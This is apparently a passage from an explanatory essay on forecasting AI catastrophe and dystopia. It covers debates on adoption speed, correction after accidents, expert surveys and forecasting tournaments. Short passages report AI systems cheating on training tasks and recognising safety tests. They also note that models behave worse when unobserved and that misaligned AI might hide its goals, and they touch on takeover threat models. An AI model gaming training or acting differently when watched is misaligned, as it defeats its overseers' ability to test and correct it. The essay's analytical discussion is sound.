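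In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they call for "dramatic institutional change". In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. One of their examples is medicine, where people who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases tend to ignore clinical trials, while sceptics cite the trials as an obstacle and go no further. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out how to make the trials faster.

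The two essays are compatible, because reforming institutions is different from restricting AI. But the optimism in the second depends on reforms that governments and companies have not yet made.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Amodei reports in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies, although four years earlier it could barely write a coherent line. In January, however, he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, which fits the Yale finding of no general disruption. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked results, such as code that has to pass a test, and open-ended tasks. In one of their tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. That result may not hold for newer models, and the researchers plan to repeat the test regularly.

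Amodei replies that slow adoption only delays AI's effects. He says businesses are adopting AI faster than they did any earlier technology, and that start-ups can replace firms that fall behind. He predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if so, that would not show that the view is wrong.

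A better objection is that the limits on the speed of adoption barely apply to some of the most dangerous uses. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model works, even if hospitals adopt it slowly. Terrorists would not wait for regulators to approve a model before using it, and a system trying to escape human control might not need many customers.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against gradual disempowerment, which happens through adoption and could be just as complete if it took thirty years.

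If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, a sudden takeover that ends in extinction is unlikely in the period they cover. Dystopia remains possible, and they expect familiar harms such as inequality. Like Amodei, they have a stake in their view, because they are working on a book about it and used the 2026 essay to launch their non-profit research organisation, STABL. This does not count against either argument.

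### Correction after accidents

Societies often make technology safer after it has killed people. About 1,500 people died when the *Titanic* sank in 1912, and by 1914 governments had agreed that passenger ships should carry enough lifeboats for everyone on board. If AI follows this pattern, early accidents will lead to rules before anything irreversible happens.

Developers already correct small failures. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat on training tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then began to misbehave in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. According to Amodei, the company solved the problem by telling Claude it was welcome to cheat because doing so would help researchers understand the tasks. California and New York have also passed early laws requiring leading developers to be more open about safety. Amodei favours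 starting with such laws and adding stricter ones if evidence of danger grows.

This approach prevents a lasting disaster only if a smaller harm comes first and people can trace it to its cause. They must then act before the danger outgrows their response, while they still have the power to act. Their response could be too slow. If the damage AI could do doubles every six months and a law takes three years to follow an accident, the possible damage will be 64 times as large by the time the law applies.

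Some bad outcomes would give much clearer warnings than others.

| Outcome | Possible warning | Why correction might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Job and wage figures | Owners of AI companies might block taxes and reforms |
| Biological attack | Failed or small attacks | The first successful attack might kill millions |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Bad behaviour in weaker systems | A stronger system might hide its goals |
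| AI-enabled coup | Leaders weaken the checks on their power | Secret loyalties might stay hidden until the coup |
| Permanent surveillance state | Each new police power | Opposition gets harder to organise with each step |
| Gradual disempowerment | People's income and influence shrink | There may be no accident to react to |

Misaligned AI is a difficult case because the warnings might stop just as the danger grows. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some safety tests that it was being tested. In another experiment, when researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it acted as if nobody was testing it, its behaviour got worse. So a model that passes its tests may still be unsafe. Amodei adds that training may contain many traps that developers notice only when it is too late.

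A clear warning does not guarantee a response either. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order would fill an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. In January 2026, American federal law still did not require these companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

Correction therefore protects well against harms that are visible and start small. It can prevent extinction only if lesser disasters come first. It also works badly against dystopias that arrive through many small changes. Amodei thinks a country might come to dominate others through surveillance and propaganda without the danger ever being obvious.

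Opinion within the industry changed quickly in 2026. In January Amodei called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because companies or countries that held back would lose to those that didn't. By September he had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He told CBS News that the speed of progress was a "warning sign" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the heads of other large AI companies supported a slowdown.

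This is some evidence that people respond to warnings before a catastrophe. But a public statement doesn't bind anyone, and a slowdown works only if competitors join it. A leading company might also benefit from an agreement that preserved its lead, though the danger could still be real.

### The record of failed predictions

People who have heard many warnings of catastrophes that have not happened may reasonably give an AI disaster a low probability unless they see strong evidence that AI is different. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but the famines of that decade killed far fewer. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would give small groups the power to cause mass destruction, but nobody has yet used them to kill millions.

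A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns this into a rough number. If something has failed to happen *n* times, the chance that it happens next time is 1/(*n* + 2). Thirty failed predictions of doom would give the next one a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%. This is lower than many estimates of p(doom), but still high for the end of humanity. The figure also depends on which predictions are counted. Adding a hundred dates that preachers had set for the end of the world would bring it below 1%, even though those predictions had nothing to do with AI.

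Some predictions failed because people acted on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of these gases, and later to end it. The disaster did not happen, but the warning was correct. Such cases show that correction can work, but they don't justify ignoring warnings. Joy may have been early. Amodei quotes him at length because he thinks AI could soon make Joy's prediction come true.

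Another reply is that survivors can only observe a history in which humanity survived. Suppose someone thinks the risk of extinction since 1945 was equally likely to have been 1% or 50%. Normally, survival would raise the probability of the lower risk from 50% to about 66%, because 0.99/(0.99 + 0.50) = 0.66. On this view, the probability should stay at 50%, because nobody could have observed extinction and so survival is not evidence for either risk.

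The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests that this goes too far. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, the prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. Philosophers still disagree about such cases. But we would know about smaller disasters, since a war or plague that killed a third of humanity would leave billions of witnesses. If modern technology often came close to killing everyone, some disasters of that size would probably have happened. None has happened since 1945, although there have been close calls, such as in 1983, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

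The historical record gives some reason to start with a low probability of extinction, though it does not rule extinction out. It offers much less reassurance about dystopia, which people have lived through and documented. Slavery lasted for centuries, and totalitarian governments ruled much of Europe and Asia in the twentieth century. But no such regime has covered the whole world, and the worst fell or softened. This is a reason to expect future dystopias to be reversible, as long as rulers still depend on other people's cooperation.

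Hopeful predictions have a poor record too. Amodei points out that people at the start of the twentieth century thought they had put war behind them, and that American policymakers later expected trade to make China freer. Someone who dismisses today's predictions of catastrophe because Ehrlich was wrong should be equally wary of promises that AI will end disease in ten years.

All these comparisons assume that AI resembles earlier technologies, which has become harder to believe as AI has improved. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms, and when machines took over farm work, people eventually found jobs in factories and then offices. Amodei doubts this will happen again, because AI could learn the new jobs too. Unlike ploughs and looms, AI also helps to build its own successors.

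## Surveys of AI researchers

People who know these arguments well weigh them differently, and those who publish their views may not be typical of the field. Surveys also reach researchers who have never written about the future of AI. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest published results are from the October 2023 survey. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, still described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

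### How the survey works

In 2023 AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It had working email addresses for 18,459 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 of them, or 15%, answered at least one question. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts offered each person $50 for about 15 minutes' work.

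In the main question, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then assign probabilities, totaling 100%, to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

Their answers are therefore conditional forecasts. If a researcher sees a 60% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, the researcher's overall probability of an extremely bad outcome from them is 6%.

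### What researchers answered

The 2023 figures below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the 2022 averages come from its *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023).

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 23% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% | 26% |
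| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 9% | 14% |

The medians add up to only 75% because each is the middle answer for one outcome, and those answers can come from different people. The means add up to 100%. On average, researchers gave the two good outcomes a combined 52% and the two bad ones 27%.

Of the respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. One in ten respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

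Respondents also answered one of three questions, which AI Impacts assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What the question covers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run effect (the five-outcome question) | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
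| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. News reports often simplified the median result. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but none of the four questions was about extinction alone.

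Opinion has not moved steadily in one direction. The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely good one fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there. The share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The mean probability for that outcome then fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but this probably does not explain the fall, because researchers from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

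About 55% of respondents also said that concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

These answers are now three years old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower pace while 38% chose a faster one. Researchers may well have become more worried, but the two surveys asked different people different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

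### How the choice of people changes the answer

The survey's main strength is that AI Impacts invited researchers based on their publications, not their interest in risk. Polls of groups formed around that interest give much higher figures.

In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The corresponding question in AI Impacts' survey did not specify a time frame, and the answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

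The attendees were leading figures in AI safety and related fields. They have probably thought about the subject far more than the typical AI researcher, which is a reason to take them seriously. But people seldom make a career of preventing something they consider very unlikely, so a group like this would give high estimates even if the risk were low. The poll shows what this community believes, but not whether knowledge or self-selection explains it. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, one of several studies of why informed people disagree, is more useful for answering that question.

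Self-selection can have a large effect even among non-experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject. Before the event, the audience's mean answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. Small changes to the question and two more years of AI progress may account for some of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are likely to be worried already.

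An older poll shows the same pattern within a single study. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports answers collected in 2012 and 2013 from 170 respondents, most of whom had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on AGI. On average, the respondents gave a 31% chance that human-level AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Those from the AGI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 24% on average, whereas a group of highly cited AI researchers put it at 8%. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to produce well-founded predictions.

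Their total of 31% for the two bad outcomes matches AI Impacts' 2022 average and is close to the 27% from 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a different mix of conferences would have changed the 2022 figure.

Other broad surveys of AI researchers have mixed results, but they are less alarming than polls of groups worried about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) lists several. In a 2019 survey that used the same five outcomes, 524 researchers gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad one. In 2022, 36% of 327 language-technology researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where AI would end up, while 17% were pessimistic. Concern about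 catastrophe is therefore common among researchers, though usually only a minority think catastrophe is likely.

### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and their views might differ from those of the people who did. In the five-outcome question, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. The share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the others would have given a probability that high, to about 91%, if all of them would have.

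In a 2024 forum discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano worked through a less extreme case, in which worried researchers were three times as likely as others to respond. A 40% share in the survey would then correspond to only about 20% of all researchers.

A smaller bias would be enough to lower the median. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If researchers with that view were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only half of the field. With any stronger bias, the true median would be below 5%.

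Grace thinks this kind of bias probably didn't produce the result. A response rate of 15% is fairly normal for a survey this large, and an analysis of earlier surveys suggested a rate of about 10% for one sent to over 20,000 people. Few researchers quit when they reached the questions about extinction, since 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and on average 96% answered each question they saw. Grace calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried, the median would still be 5%.

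About 15% of the people who opened the survey, 492 in all, left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction did not come up until the third, so few can have left because of it.

Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole group. Their answers are the best evidence, because people campaigning about AI risk cannot be responsible for them.

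This convincingly answers the charge of bias, but it does not make the estimate a more reliable forecast, because it relies on the people who had thought about the question least. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%. The paper also includes a much more dramatic comparison, in which 71% of the group that had thought more put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. The 71% figure is hard to reconcile with the 5% median the paper reports elsewhere for people who had thought more, so it is not safe to rely on.

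AI Impacts also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share of people working in industry was 61% as high among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as high. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Seniority seems to have had little effect on the answers. Among respondents with over 10,000 citations, 56.3% put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, close to the overall figure. Among those who had spent at least 20 years in their field, 48% did, so their median was slightly below 5%.

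One known response bias would tend to lower the survey's risk estimates rather than raise them. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there gave a median of 10% for human extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America.

### Wording and anchoring

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions reflected the outlook of people worried about existential risk. Repeated questions about disaster may lead respondents to consider it more likely.

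Part of the survey avoids this problem. The five-outcome question offers as many good outcomes as bad ones, and half of the respondents had considered everyday harms such as misinformation before the survey first mentioned extinction. But Dietterich has a point about the survey as a whole. It asked about 11 worrying scenarios, and the published results contain no matching list of hopes, such as cures for major diseases. Two foundations that support work on AI risk, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the survey. Grace replies that such surveys are easy to fund, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias.

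The wording of the questions affected the answers. Researchers asked about extinction caused by AI gave a mean estimate of 16.2%, while those asked about extinction caused by a failure to control AI gave 19.4%. The second is one kind of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The groups were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

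Questions about timing produced a much bigger inconsistency. Researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance that they could do so for every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues accept that effects like this are evidence against the forecasts' accuracy.

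A related problem is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. In an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, some college graduates saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before estimating the risk of extinction from AI. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI researchers who wrote 5% might similarly have meant only that the risk was very small.

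Grace doubts this, because a researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them meant something tiny. Grace adds that the effect has appeared in only one study. She also notes that researchers who have thought more about AI risk, and so have probably seen such comparisons before, give similar or slightly higher numbers.

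These replies make it unlikely that 5% means one in a million. They do less to rule out the weaker claim that many respondents had no settled estimate and chose a figure that sounded small enough. If they did, the difference between 5% and 2% or 10% means very little.

### Skill at building AI and skill at predicting its effects

AI researchers know more than most people about what the technology can do. But whether it leads to a good future also depends on what governments, companies and voters do with it, and training in machine learning gives no special insight into coups or elections. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that specialists in many fields have predicted poorly.

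Researchers have also misjudged progress in their own field. In 2023 they collectively forecast that AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before that. By 2026 AI systems were proving major open conjectures. People still guide some of this work, but the forecast looks decades too late.

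That mistake suggests that many respondents imagined institutions would have several decades to prepare. Anyone who was hopeful because of that now has less reason to be. The mistake does not show that researchers are too optimistic about the outcome, because they answered the five-outcome question on the assumption that very capable machines will exist, regardless of when.

The average of many estimates can be more accurate than most of the individual estimates if their errors cancel out. When people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, so the average may be close. But AI researchers read the same papers and news and tend to work for similar employers, so many of them may be wrong in the same direction, and surveying more of them would not correct that.

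Grace gives a more modest reason to listen to the researchers surveyed. People often used to say that nobody who works on AI worries about existential risk, and the survey shows that this is false. This supports taking the risk seriously, but the survey cannot establish whether the probability is 1%, 5% or 20%.

### Why the survey says little about dystopia

The five-outcome question gives human extinction as its only example of an "extremely bad" effect. One researcher might put a permanent world dictatorship in the same category, while another might call it "on balance bad" because people would survive. A world where people are comfortable but have no say in their future could count as bad, neutral or even good. Adding up the answers therefore doesn't give a probability of dystopia. The 27% average for the two bad outcomes includes extinction and milder disappointments, and may leave out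 dystopias that some respondents considered neutral or good.

The question is also about the long run, so answers to it can leave out a dystopia that eventually ends. Nadia, the invented respondent, gives extinction and a locked-in dystopia 5% each and a reversible dystopia 15%. She would count the reversible dystopia as a good outcome because she expects the world to recover. If she puts a locked-in dystopia under "on balance bad", her answer for "extremely bad" is 5%, the same as the researchers' median, although she sees a 20% chance of dystopia. For someone deciding whether to have a child, the 15% chance of a reversible dystopia could matter more than any of the risks her answer includes.

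The separate questions about extinction combine it with permanent and severe disempowerment, and Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind, and in Grace's experience AI researchers more often worry about problems other than extinction. Extinction may therefore account for only a small part of the published figures.

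In the part of the survey most relevant to dystopia, researchers rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, roughly the time in which a child born now would grow up. About 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, 71% said the same of AI making economic inequality worse, and 47% said it of automation leaving most people economically powerless. These ratings can't be read as probabilities, because a researcher might choose "extreme concern" for something likely and fairly harmful or for something unlikely and terrible.

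## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Forecasting tournaments and panels require more of participants than the AI Impacts survey, which asked researchers for about 15 minutes and paid them the same whatever they answered. Organizers recruit some participants for their past accuracy, collect written reasons, and reward good forecasts when the results can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, ran the largest tournament on existential risk in 2022. Since 2025 it has also run a panel that answers new questions about AI every month.

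### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI, so the experts may have been more worried than others in their fields.

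The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then refined them in teams. The experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments only in the later stages. The organisers gave prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better. For questions about the years up to 2030, they could also reward accuracy directly.

A prize for accurate forecasts about 2100 would come too late to motivate forecasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, recommends reciprocal scoring instead. Participants gave their own forecasts and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who guessed best scored highest. This method rewards people for predicting others' opinions, and those who do that well may or may not be good at predicting the future.

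Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
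| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction is eight times as high. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, suggests this is because people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI could hunt for survivors. When the organisers asked superforecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, they gave AI the largest share despite their low estimates.

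Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring also gave lower estimates. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median 3% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for AI experts overall. Superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting one another's answers, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

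The organisers had hoped that the two groups would learn from each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. They suspect that people looked for evidence that fitted what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

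*The Extinction Tournament* quotes a more ordinary explanation from Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions. Many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as hype, and he could not get them to look at it closely. The institute tried again in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a smaller debate about AI alone.

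### How the forecasts held up

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts judging their own fields, and that both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

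Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. These are the average chances they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

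Both groups, however, overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The two groups tied on overall accuracy, so their record gives no reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100. Comparing individuals doesn't help either, because the institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

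Even a clear winner would have provided little evidence about whose forecasts for 2100 are more accurate. Many of the resolved questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, so forecasters could do well by expecting little to change. That approach would fail badly if AI caused sudden, major change.

The mistakes about AI are more informative. Someone who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the olympiad probably expected powerful AI to be a long way off. If that is why their estimate of the risk was low, they should raise it. A survey after the tournament gives an idea of by how much. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 among the superforecasters surveyed was 0.225%, and it rose to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

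The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI would be built, but it was still only a sixth of the experts'. Most of the gap remained, so the two groups must disagree about more than whether AGI is coming. They may have imagined different kinds of AGI. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement was over how powerful AI would become this century. The experts' better record on AI progress is a reason to trust them more on how powerful AI will become, but a much weaker reason to trust them more on whether powerful AI would kill people.

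Forecasting a dystopia also requires predicting politics, and predictions about AI have been less accurate there. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that most of the technical predictions in an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. People who foresaw the speed of AI progress by extending trends have no similar trends to extend for coups or elections.

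### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run until 2028. LEAP surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. Most of the public respondents had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to represent the country, but they may still follow AI news more closely than other Americans.

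*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's summary of the first three waves, found hardly any difference between the forecasts of different professions, such as economists and AI industry staff. Only 7.8% of the comparisons between professions were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Experts within the same profession disagreed much more. Across the panel, a quarter of the experts thought it at least 81% likely that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. Another quarter put the chance at 30% or less.

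The median answer to that question was 60%. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI appears to have solved one of the problems in September 2026. Todd, who is on the panel, also compared several of its 2025 forecasts with what happened. Only 23% of the experts had expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. By September 2026, it was solving 94% of them.

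The panel has done better on the economy so far. Most forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. The median expert predicted that white-collar employment in the United States would grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. That would leave about 4.5% fewer such jobs than the trend implies, a noticeable loss but far from the 10% to 20% unemployment that Amodei has said AI could cause within five years. The median expert also expected people to use generative AI for 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this combination of fast technical progress and slow economic change, but two years is too short to tell whether they are right.

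### Expectations in spring 2026

In Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey about how important AI will be by 2040. The question uses a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts give AI a 70% chance of reaching at least level 8, up from 63% in 2025. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. These shifts are modest, and 11% of participants lowered their forecasts by more than a full level. The survey closed four months before AI apparently solved a Millennium Prize Problem.

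Silver's scale measures the size of AI's effect, not whether the effect is good, so a permanent AI-run dictatorship might score 10. On a separate question about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected it to be somewhat or very positive. Most experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

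The median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expects this around 2050 if it happens. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all of their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

### The slow and rapid scenarios

Several of the later forecasts depend on how fast AI improves by the end of 2030. LEAP describes a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for what AI can do reliably and at a reasonable cost, whether or not people choose to use it.

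| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews the literature well but rarely solves hard problems in a new way | AI does years of research in days or weeks and develops cancer cures by itself |
| Software | AI can do about half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | AI outperforms any human engineer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
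| Physical work | Some home robots can slowly make coffee and load a dishwasher | AI matches or surpasses the best people |

AI in late 2026 fits neither scenario. In mathematics it has gone well past the slow scenario, in which people still make almost all genuine scientific breakthroughs. Todd reports that by October it had solved hundreds of important open problems. But it has not developed cures for cancer by itself or matched people at physical work. Four years remain before the deadline, and the slow scenario looks less likely than it did when the panel first considered it.

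The institute's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the rapid-progress scenario would best match the world in 2030. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that outcome if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert should then predict a share of 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%, or 34%. Someone who misread the question would have answered 30%, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it this way.

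The institute corrected the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Researchers on the project defended the question itself, because they can score the forecasts against the panel's vote in 2030. That is a sensible aim, but the 23% is a poor guide to how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, because nobody knows which question each respondent was answering.

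Another complaint was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, which might have made respondents treat fast progress as normal. A researcher on the project replied that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. AI progress in mathematics has since weakened the complaint, but it still partly applies to household robots.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

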